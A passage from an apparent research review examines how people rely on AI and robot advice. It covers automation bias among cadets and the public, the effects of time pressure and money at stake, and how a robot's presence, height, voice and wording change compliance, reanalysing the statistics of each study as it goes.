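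Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is worth following. That figure is probably far too high. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI and the participant already agreed. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 12% of rounds. In that case, most of the "rejections" must have come from people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it.

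Kahn and colleagues think military training may have helped the cadets resist, though they say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were all at an American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public. The cadets also received a little course credit.

The difference in skill between the cadets and the public may matter most. Members of the public scored 52% on a question with two options, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets were still less likely to accept wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

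*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier analysis of the public survey, used all 9,000 respondents, without restricting age or education. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The most accurate people changed their answers more often for a well-tested AI (about 20%) than for one still in testing (16%), while the least accurate changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. The pattern at West Point therefore also appears among civilians who are good at the task, and may depend more on being able to tell the aircraft apart than on being a soldier.

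In the same survey, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI switched most often, after 25% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Cadets also scored well above the public on AI knowledge and experience, which is another possible reason for their lower switching rate.

### Would trained operators do the same?

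Horowitz and Kahn originally argued that the public could stand in for military personnel on the aircraft task because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The West Point results suggest that they do differ. Raees and Papangelis argue more generally that lay people and online workers may not represent the people who would use a system. This concern applies to the drone experiments, whose participants were students and paid online volunteers, and to some extent to the West Point study, where the cadets were still students answering a 12-minute survey.

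Evidence from serving personnel differs even more from the drone results. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

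This is probably the best available evidence on how trained people respond to AI advice about killing, although it involves a decision-support system rather than an embodied robot. How to interpret it depends on why they refused. An officer who rejects a strike because too many civilians would die may still believe everything the AI said about the target. That refusal would be a moral judgement about the strike rather than aversion to algorithms. It would also fit the drone experiments, in which people were more willing to change their minds when doing so spared a target.

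Holbrook and colleagues say their task wasn't meant to model how the military identifies targets, and they call for experiments with soldiers, police and medical staff. Their participants were trying to remember a tick or a tilde. Once the symbol had gone, they could learn nothing more from the photograph, so the robot was their only source of new evidence. Operators may be able to look again, ask a colleague or wait. They may also know how often the system has been wrong, and they have rules about when they may fire. All of this should reduce blind switching, if they have time to use it.

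The absence of a real victim could distort the results in either direction. Giving way to the robot has no consequences for a participant and avoids an argument, so people might be more stubborn if the consequences were real. They might also be more eager to share the blame with a machine. Participants said they took the simulation seriously, but we can't tell from that which effect would be stronger. Holbrook suggests in UC Merced's news release that the findings could apply to police officers deciding whether to use force and paramedics deciding whom to treat first. The findings are a good reason to test those groups, but we can't use them to predict how often police officers or paramedics would change their decisions.

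Training doesn't reliably stop people from wrongly trusting an automated system or wrongly overriding it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. They attribute the accidents partly to the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

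## What do time pressure and high stakes do to reliance?

In some experiments, people relied somewhat more on an AI's advice when they had a shorter deadline, but in others they did not. Having small sums of money at stake has tended to make people slightly less willing to ask for advice and follow it. None of these experiments used an embodied assistant. The robot evacuations described earlier had no unhurried version for comparison, so they can't show whether people followed the robot because of the urgency.

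### How urgency could push people either way

Someone in a hurry has less time to compare advice with other evidence, and stress can narrow what they notice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, suggest that AI advice also works as an anchor, a starting point that people then adjust. Adjusting takes effort, so a hurried person may stop early and end up close to the AI's recommendation. Accepting advice is also an easy default, since anyone who rejects it has to find another answer.

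Time pressure may make people rely less on advice. Advice takes time to hear and weigh, and people who already have an answer can save that time by ignoring it. They may also fall back on habit or existing beliefs. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which criminal investigators who were short of time relied more on their existing beliefs and less on outside information. Evacuees who head for the entrance they know may be doing something similar, since a familiar route, like a robot already pointing the way, is quick to follow.

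An emergency combines a short deadline, stress and serious consequences, and these can have different effects. A countdown on a screen leaves people less time but may not frighten them. A person trapped in a lift may be terrified but have no urgent decision to make. A surgeon planning next month's operation faces serious consequences but has plenty of time, and so has good reason to check advice more carefully.

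### When is it worth checking?

In a hypothetical example, a robot tells someone in an unfamiliar building which way to go. Following it immediately has a 0.6 chance of being right. Checking first, perhaps by finding a floor plan, raises the chance of choosing correctly to 0.9, but the person may miss the deadline, which counts as failure.

If checking has a 40% chance of overrunning, it succeeds 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9), so following the robot is better. If the chance is only 20%, checking succeeds 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and is better. The two options are equally good when the chance is one in three. A shorter deadline can therefore make it sensible to follow the robot, even if the person's opinion of it hasn't changed.

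Whether it is better to check the advice also depends on how likely it seems to be right. If following it is right only 40% of the time, checking is better until the chance of missing the deadline by doing so reaches about 56%. Some checks, such as glancing at a nearby exit sign, take so little time that they are unlikely to make a person miss the deadline, so time pressure is a weak explanation for skipping them.

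Making every failure worse by the same amount doesn't change whether it's better to check the advice or simply follow it, unless checking takes effort. Suppose avoiding that effort is worth five cents to someone, and the chance of overrunning is 20%. Checking raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points, which is worth 1.2 cents if a correct choice earns 10 cents and 12 cents if it earns a dollar, so only the larger prize makes checking worthwhile. But if the chance of overrunning is 40%, a larger prize only strengthens the case for following the advice without checking.

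In this model, higher stakes make people check advice more when they have time and follow it more when they don't. Results from experiments that change only the stakes or only the time available may therefore not generalise. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment that varied both pay and time limits in a low-stakes task. The effects on whether people took AI advice were mixed and depended on the combination of pay and time limit.

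People may also misjudge the odds. Someone who wrongly believes there is no time to look around will follow a robot they barely trust, and to an observer, this looks the same as overtrust.

### Do shorter deadlines increase reliance?

#### Pathologists with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was not embodied. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The image and the AI's estimate blurred with 2.5 seconds left, but experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

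The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance an expert moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. Scores range from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer).

Mean reliance rose significantly, from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (paired, one-tailed t-test, t(27) = −2.80, p = 0.005). The researchers give no interval for the increase, but the test result implies a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.10. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a two-tailed test, which also allows for a decrease, and reports means of 0.48 and 0.54 (p = 0.017). The countdown probably raised the score, but perhaps only slightly.

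It is less certain that a higher score means the AI had more influence. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who never looked at the AI but gave a slightly different answer the second time would still seem to rely on it. The experts' unaided estimates were also less accurate with the countdown, missing the true figure by 15.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.6 without it. If those hurried estimates were more erratic, the experts would have moved further from them in the second round even without the AI's influence.

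The extra reliance did not lead to more reversals of correct judgements. In the reanalysis, the experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points from the true figure, against 19.4), but with only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

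The countdown may not have caused much stress. The experts' average confidence was almost the same with it (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65). Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit for each one.

#### Different kinds of assistance

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the effect of a deadline depends on when people see the advice. Participants played doctors who used a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI adviser was again not embodied. Its on-screen text recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the question, while others answered first and could then change their minds. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements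 and questions with no advice.

A timer showed participants a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed. The study measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown with the question rose from 51% without timers to 56% with them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People also kept working quickly in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, so the untimed blocks didn't reliably show how people respond when unhurried. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people timers throughout or not at all.

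| Assistance in the second experiment | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Accuracy score, no timers | Accuracy score, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 66% | 51% |
| Advice shown with the question | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |

The timers clearly raised overreliance on advice shown with the question (p = 0.008), by between 7 and 29 percentage points based on the standard errors. Overreliance rose only marginally when people had to answer first and fell slightly in the mixed group.

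Part of the increase may come from people's own mistakes. People who saw the advice with the question never recorded an independent answer, so a match with the AI doesn't prove that they copied it. Hurried people made more mistakes even without advice, and some of those mistakes could match the AI's inferior recommendations.

Even so, the timers lowered accuracy by only three points when people saw advice with the question, compared with 15 when they worked alone. This fits the follow-or-check model, in which a fairly good adviser becomes more useful as checking becomes harder. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from 2009. Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable automated aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid more and did at least as well as it would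 have alone.

#### When hurry doesn't increase reliance

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning questions and an optional text chatbot, which was secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Some participants had 30 seconds per question and the rest had no limit. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% with no limit to 33% with the limit.

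The time limit didn't make people consult the chatbot more often. Those with the limit consulted it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for those without. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without the limit. They also followed correct advice less often (67.4%, compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some of them ran out of time before they could use it.

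Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had before their first answer from the time they had to reconsider it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time before their first answer didn't consistently raise reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually lowered it. People who have already answered can keep their answer by doing nothing, so a short deadline makes them more likely to keep it.

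These experiments suggest that time pressure makes people more likely to give whichever answer is quickest. This is often the AI's answer when the advice is already on the screen and they have no answer yet, but often their own when they would have to open a chatbot or revise a decision. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differed in many other ways, but it fits both the increases and the decreases in reliance.

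If an emergency robot starts pointing as soon as the alarm sounds, following it may be the quickest option. People who are already walking towards an exit when the robot intercepts them may be more likely to carry on to that exit.

#### Military decisions

Results from military tasks are also inconclusive. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels decided whether a drone should attack. They had either 4 or 15 seconds, and an AI advised them in half of the conditions. How often they attacked depended on the scenario, and neither the time limit nor the AI had a significant effect. But the researchers analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they agreed with the AI, so they could have missed a change in reliance.

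Participants felt less responsible both with the shorter time limit (70.8, against 73.3, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when the AI advised them (69.1, against 75.2). This gives some support to the idea that people hand over responsibility along with a decision, although the differences are small and the adviser wasn't a robot.

Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people received automated advice while assigning unmanned vehicles to missions. Participants detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. We can't learn much about time pressure from the West Point aircraft task, because its time limits varied together with image quality.

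#### How settled is the question?

Some researchers treat the effect of time pressure as established. *Offloading Score* (2026) refers to "robust evidence" that it increases reliance on external tools, and uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance. Twenty people had one hour for a coding task and 20 had four hours, and a valid measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores. This test works only if time pressure does increase reliance, so higher scores couldn't also be new evidence that it does.

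In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings on time pressure mixed and cite a luggage-screening experiment as a case where it reduced reliance. But Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiment as a sign that time pressure may encourage overreliance.

### Fast advice and slow advice

An assistant can also save people time by advising them sooner, but its advice may then be less accurate. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied this trade-off with 17 people in virtual-reality headsets. The participants looked down on a dark landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The colour of a marker over the object showed the AI's advice, so the adviser was not embodied.

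In some blocks the advice appeared instantly and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time. When the advice was wrong, people were correct 50.2% of the time with the instant version and 61.1% with the delayed one. When the advice was right, they were correct 87.1% of the time with the instant version and 90.3% with the delayed one.

When instant advice was wrong, people got half the answers wrong. They would have got almost every answer wrong if they had followed it blindly, so Baker and colleagues' term for their response, "blind compliance", is too strong.

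Weighting these figures by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 79% with the instant advice and 87% with the delayed advice. Copying the AI every time would have given 78% and 90%. By using their own judgement, people therefore did barely better than the AI alone with the instant advice and slightly worse with the delayed advice, even though they avoided many of the AI's errors.

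The experiment can't show how much of the difference the delay caused, because the adviser's speed and reliability changed together. People would normally find a more reliable adviser harder to resist when it is wrong, but they resisted this one more often, which suggests that the delay helped. However, some may have answered before the delayed advice appeared, in which case they weren't resisting it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the lighting stayed the same, so one version may have been harder than the other. Both versions had a 2.5-second deadline, so the result doesn't show what happens when people have less time.

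### What happens when money is at stake?

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people answer questions they should decline to answer. The researchers chose six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, because their text-based AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer and had no deadline.

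In the first two experiments, which had no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The table shows the results without money at stake, then with it.

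| | Rule explained once | Reminder with every question | Reminder, and advice shown automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | n/a |
| Questions declined, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Questions declined, without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Correct answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |

Having money at stake made people ask for less advice in both experiments where they had a choice. It also made people with access to AI decline more often, but only when they saw a reminder with every question. These effects were small compared with the effect of having access to the AI.

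Under these payment rules, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, people with AI and money at stake got 16% right and declined 8%, which leaves about 76% wrong. They lost about six cents per question on average. People without AI lost about half a cent, mainly because they declined much more often.

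Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined pay with immediate feedback. Participants given both rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those given neither. The feedback showed participants when they had just got a question wrong, so the pay may have contributed little to the difference.

We can't infer much from either result about how people would behave in a fire. Ten cents gave participants a reason to be careful without frightening them, and they could take as long as they liked to answer. They could also safely answer "I don't know", whereas someone in a burning building remains in danger while undecided.

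### Does urgency explain why people follow robots in emergencies?

The robot evacuation experiments described earlier can't show how time pressure affects reliance, because none of them had the same robot give the same bad directions to people with time to think.

The group in Merced whose robot was switched off shows that a robot's directions matter during an emergency, but not that the emergency makes people more receptive to them. The calm tour beforehand can't serve as a non-emergency comparison, because following the robot was part of the task then, and the robot wasn't leading anyone past a safe exit towards danger.

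A slowly spreading fire would be a better comparison for a fast one than a completely calm situation. People with no reason to leave a building might follow a robot out of curiosity, which would make the results hard to interpret.

People also rely heavily on robots when there is no deadline. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants had no deadline for deciding and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Urgency might make people defer even more often.

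Urgency causes overtrust only if it makes people follow a robot more than the shorter deadline justifies, so finding that people follow robots more when hurried wouldn't be enough to show overtrust. In the invented example, a person with a 40% chance of overrunning should follow a robot that is right 60% of the time. In Merced, people could have looked around quickly and the robot's route was visibly dangerous, so a deadline would be a weak reason to follow it. But if the mock fire had been real, the volunteers might not have had time to stop and look for another exit.

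## Do a body, a human-like look and a manner of asking change compliance?

A robot's body, human-like look and manner of asking can each change compliance, but none does so reliably. People seem more willing to grant an odd request when the robot is in the room with them. They often like a human-like assistant better than a machine-like one, but in experiments at Georgia Tech they tended to follow the human-like one less. Polite wording made a household robot more acceptable at first, but didn't clearly change how many people did what it asked.

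Researchers often change several of these features at once. Replacing a talking computer with a humanoid robot, for example, adds both a physical presence and a human-like look. They can isolate the effect of presence by showing people the same robot in person or on video, and the effect of voice by having a person or a speech synthesiser read the same sentences. Much of the evidence on voices comes from assistants without bodies, so it is useful here only as a comparison.

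### Being in the same room

The review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) examines the "embodiment hypothesis", the idea that a physical body measurably affects social interactions. Most social robots don't need to touch anything to do their job, so it isn't obvious that a body is worth the extra cost.

In an experiment published in 2011, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. When the robot was in the room, people were more likely to comply with an unusual request to throw books away, and they gave it more personal space.

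The difference remained when the researchers added 3-D information to make the robot's gestures clearer, which suggests it didn't arise simply because people watching on video found it harder to tell what the robot was pointing at. People may find it harder to refuse a robot standing nearby, or easier to dismiss a strange instruction as a mistake when it comes from a screen.

*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen. But it assessed the direction of the effects, not their average size, so the advantage could be small. Some experiments found no advantage. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, about half of participants kept doing a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop, and the researchers found no effect of the robot's embodiment. In the drone task by Holbrook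 and colleagues, the physical robot was no more persuasive than a projected one.

*Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) compared a humanoid robot, iCub, with a talking computer as advisers. Participants had 30 minutes to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. At each step, they indicated what they would do and could ask the adviser what it would do and why. Depending on the version, the adviser explained its choice by citing the features that most influenced it or by contrasting it with the participant's choice.

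When the adviser gave contrasting explanations, people switched to the robot's choice in 65% of the steps where they asked why, compared with 47% for the computer (p = 0.038). The rates did not differ significantly when people heard only a recommendation.

The test result implies that each group had 11 people and that the true gap could be from 1 to 35 percentage points. Matarese and colleagues also made several comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. They tested the computer in Germany and the robot in Italy, so the location might explain the gap. Even if the robot was more persuasive, the reason might have been its human-like look rather than its presence.

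Both advisers were experts at the task, so following them wasn't overtrust. But following them may have hindered learning. People who had worked without an adviser outscored three of the four advised groups on a test afterwards.

Physical presence may matter more for a socially awkward request, such as throwing away somebody's books, than for a question of fact, such as which symbol was on a photograph. That would fit the results of the 2011 experiment and the drone task, but these are only two experiments.

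### A human-like look

In the virtual emergency in Merced, more people followed the human-like robot than the other robot, but the human-like robot also gestured more. However, *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites four other studies that varied a robot's human-likeness and found no significant effect on compliance.

The results of *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) are less clear. A robot tried to persuade people to reallocate resources and succeeded in 22 of 36 attempts. It succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts when it wore clothes and had what the researchers call self-knowledge, and in 6 of 12 when it had neither. If these features made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

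#### A tall robot and a short one

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, varied a robot's height, a feature unrelated to looking human. They built a wheeled service table from stackable modules so they could make it 95 cm or 132 cm tall without changing the rest of the design. The 44 participants, all students, had just heard that the experiment was over and were sitting in an armchair waiting for their course credit when the robot rolled in. Its tablet displayed an invitation to answer 300 questions voluntarily, and they could stop after every 25.

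People answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. The gap is moderate (about 0.6 standard deviations) but only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the true difference could be close to zero or as large as about 105 questions. Nearly as many people picked up the tablet from the tall robot (15 of 22) as from the short one (17 of 22), so height seems to have mainly affected how long people kept answering.

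This is the opposite of what happens between people, where taller people tend to be more persuasive. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who spoke through a remote-controlled robot had less authority when the robot was shorter than the listener. A human was making the request there, so the listener may have judged the robot's height as they would a person's.

Participants felt less discomfort with the short robot than with the taller one (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale), but rated the two about equally warm and competent. A less imposing robot may therefore be better at asking for a favour, but not necessarily at directing people out of a burning building, where they might prefer one that looks in charge.

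### A human-like voice or personality

In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) gave 163 people a 20-question online quiz, with 30 seconds per question. After each answer, an assistant with no body commented, and people could then change their answer. The assistant used text, a synthetic voice or a voice actor's recorded voice, which included an occasional "uhm".

The assistant never endorsed an answer, and its hints were often misleading. When people had to say how many rings are on the Olympic flag, for example, it told them that the rings represent the continents and that there are seven continents. (There are five rings.)

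People changed 19.4% of their answers with the text assistant, 23.1% with the synthetic voice and 30.0% with the human voice. Only the 10.6 percentage point gap between text and the human voice was statistically significant (95% range 1.3 to 19.9). How the assistant communicated explained about 4% of the variation between people, an effect size of 0.21 on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.25 is medium.

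The human voice led to 6.9 percentage points more changes than the synthetic one, with a range from 2.5 points fewer to 16.2 points more. A human voice may have increased changes a lot or not at all, but it probably didn't reduce them much. Schreuter and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that the hint hadn't suggested, and had no group without an assistant. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, though that should have affected all three groups about equally.

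#### Liking one agent and following another

*Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025) found nearly the opposite in a similar task. Participants answered trivia questions, learned the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more human-like they thought the agent was, the less often they changed their answers, even though they found it more likable. This is a correlation with how human-like the agent seemed to participants, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of two agents.

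The second experiment was about moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. People were less influenced by the human-like agent than by the robotic one, whether the agent's advice was moral or not. The third experiment tested cooperation rather than whether people follow advice. People played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They retaliated against the human-like agent even when retaliating lowered their own score, but their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady.

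The final experiment, which simulated an automated car, comes closest to a real safety decision. People preferred the human-like agent, but whether they complied depended on the agent, the car's driving style and the situation. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) concludes that robotic agents are better when safety and compliance are the aim. This overstates the driving result, because the article also reports that people didn't consistently obey either agent. Scott-Sharoni concludes more cautiously that human qualities don't guarantee more compliance. Neither account gives sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't tell how large the differences were.

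Scott-Sharoni suggests that automation bias contributes, and that people unconsciously expect better social behaviour from a human-like agent than from a robotic one. If people see machines as objective, they may take a robotic voice more seriously on factual questions. Higher social expectations would better explain why they punished the human-like agent for failing to cooperate.

The trivia and quiz results may conflict less than they seem to. The two voices in the quiz read the same sentences, whereas Scott-Sharoni's agents also differed in social intelligence. A human-sounding voice might help a little and a friendly personality might undo the benefit, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

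### Asking, commanding and warning

A virtual-reality experiment with 57 people tested the wording of a robot's request to someone who is busy. Participants imagined that friends would arrive in 15 minutes, and had to put 20 pieces of tableware on the right shelves, with eight seconds for each. If they were too slow, another item appeared. When nine items were left, a humanoid robot came in to clean the floor, and participants had to choose between stepping aside and finishing their task.

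The robot could appeal politely, point out the benefit of a clean kitchen or give a command. It used these requests in six different pairs, and made the second request in a pair only if the person hadn't moved after ten seconds. In a control group, the robot said only that it wanted to continue cleaning.

People found sequences that began politely more acceptable (by 0.99 standard deviations), more trustworthy (1.15) and more polite (0.53) than those that began with a command. These differences were no longer significant when the robot came back for a second round. Compliance was mostly between 40% and 60% and didn't differ significantly with the wording.

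This isn't good evidence that wording makes no difference, because each group had only seven to nine people. Even if all eight people in one group had complied and only four of eight in another, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

Only 6% of participants gave the robot's way of asking as the reason for their decision, while 13% mentioned time pressure. One who gave in to a polite request followed by a command said, "Otherwise, he'll keep bugging me for another five minutes." The researchers suggest considering this combination for emergencies because compliance was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than in the control group, but the groups were so small that this is a difference of one or two people.

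Whether a robot speaks may matter more than the words it chooses. In *Vid2Real*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues showed 385 people videos of a robot that used speech, body language, both or neither. People said they were most likely to comply when the robot spoke, and adding body language to speech made no further difference. They said they were more likely to comply when it used body language alone than when it used neither.

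The right tone may depend on the task. Schreuter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people responded better to a playful robot when the task was simple and to a serious robot when the task was more serious. But the literature summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* also cites two studies in which playful and factual tones were about equally persuasive.

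#### Urging people on or holding them back

Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the Rescue*, tested opposite messages from the same robot. They had 172 students inflate 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a penny, but students lost a balloon's earnings if it burst before they cashed in. Their earnings bought chances to win a shopping voucher.

Some students played alone, and others had Pepper, a 1.21-metre humanoid robot, beside them. The robot either encouraged risk (e.g. "Why did you stop pumping?") or discouraged it ("I think you are risking too much").

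People with the discouraging robot pumped about 37% less than those who played alone (95% range 27% to 47% less). The encouraging robot made no clear difference (4% less, 95% range 14% less to 8% more). People with the discouraging robot made about 389 fewer pumps over the whole game than people with the encouraging one, or 13 fewer per balloon. Since both groups had the same robot, its appearance and presence can't explain that gap.

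The cautious advice reduced risk but wasn't good financial advice. People with the discouraging robot burst about a third fewer balloons but also earned about 36% less. Balloons were equally likely to burst at any point up to roughly 128 pumps, so the most profitable plan was to stop at around 64, and people who regularly stopped much earlier gave up money.

According to Gummerum and colleagues, earlier experiments with this game had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment, people took more risks with an encouraging robot than with a silent robot or no robot. A 2022 experiment found that encouragement had a larger effect when people also touched the robot. A 2023 experiment with virtual human and robot characters found that discouragement reduced risk-taking but encouragement had no significant effect.

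The students who played alone in 2025 happened to describe themselves as more willing to take risks, which may have hidden a modest effect of encouragement. Stopping also saves a lot of clicking, which may make it easier to persuade people to stop than to continue. If so, a robot that advises people to do less has an advantage that has little to do with how it looks or speaks.

### What people say about an unfamiliar robot

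Someone who meets a robot for the first time in an emergency can't judge it by its record. Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people at a university videos of two robots, the partly human-shaped TIAGo and a Turtlebot, which is a small box on wheels. The robots asked viewers to follow them in a fire, hand over identification or unplug another robot's internet cable, and the participants said how they would respond.

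More people said they would follow TIAGo in the fire (93%, against 79% for the Turtlebot). But more would have handed their identification to the Turtlebot (38%, against 25% for TIAGo) and unplugged the cable for it (88%, against 66%). The researchers report a significant difference between the robots, though each gap amounts to only a few people.

Participants' explanations make the reversal plausible. TIAGo's broad shoulders reminded people of a policeman or a guide, while the Turtlebot seemed too small to be an expert in a fire. For the other requests, some found the Turtlebot's small size cute and unthreatening. Smooth movement made a robot seem competent.

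The voice people preferred also depended on the request. They liked an automated voice in the fire because it sounded serious and reminded them of announcements on the London Underground. They preferred a friendly tone when the robot asked for their identification or for help with the cable. Some filled gaps in their knowledge by inventing an official role for the robot or comparing it to the robots in *Star Wars*.

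Weerawardhana and colleagues asked 50 people in an online survey which assurances would be most persuasive. For the fire, the most common first choice was repeating the instruction (12 people), although a guarantee that the assembly point was safe had a slightly higher average rating. For the identification request, most people ranked something other than repetition first, and 15 chose an explanation of how the robot had selected them. People stressed that a robot should be brief in an emergency.

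In another survey of 50 people, 94% said they would follow the robot in a fire, 26% would hand over identification and 32% would unplug the cable. The last two figures rose to 38% and 44% if a specialist, such as a security guard or maintenance officer, had sent the robot. The cable figure is much lower than the 66–88% among people who watched the videos. The surveys used different people and formats, but the gap is still a reason not to treat such answers as forecasts.

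People may also be unaware of what influences them. None of the participants in the height experiment attributed their decision to the robot's features. They said they wanted to help or were curious. Those reasons may be true, but they don't explain why participants answered more questions for the short robot.

### Why do the findings conflict?

The experiments measured different things and often can't show whether an effect is large or negligible. The ranges in the table's first two rows come from the published test results.

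| What changed | Experiment | Result | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking computer to humanoid robot, with contrasting explanations | Matarese and colleagues | Followed in 18 percentage points more of the steps | 1 to 35 points more |
| Tall robot to short robot | Faber and colleagues | 52 more questions answered | No difference to 105 more |
| Text to human voice | Schreuter and colleagues | 11 points more answers changed | 1 to 20 points more |
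| Synthetic voice to human voice | Schreuter and colleagues | 7 points more answers changed | 3 points fewer to 16 points more |
| Robotic agent to human-like agent | Scott-Sharoni | Less influence on trivia and moral judgements, mixed in the car | Not given |
| No robot to encouraging robot | Gummerum and colleagues | 4% fewer pumps | 14% fewer to 8% more |
| No robot to discouraging robot | Gummerum and colleagues | 37% fewer pumps | 27% to 47% fewer |

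The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Schreuter and colleagues cite research in which people preferred machines' advice on analytical tasks and humans' advice on social ones, and in which human-likeness increased an adviser's influence on social tasks. This could explain why the human-like agent did poorly in trivia, but the agent also did worse when people decided what to do about a restaurant's mistake, which seems like a social task.

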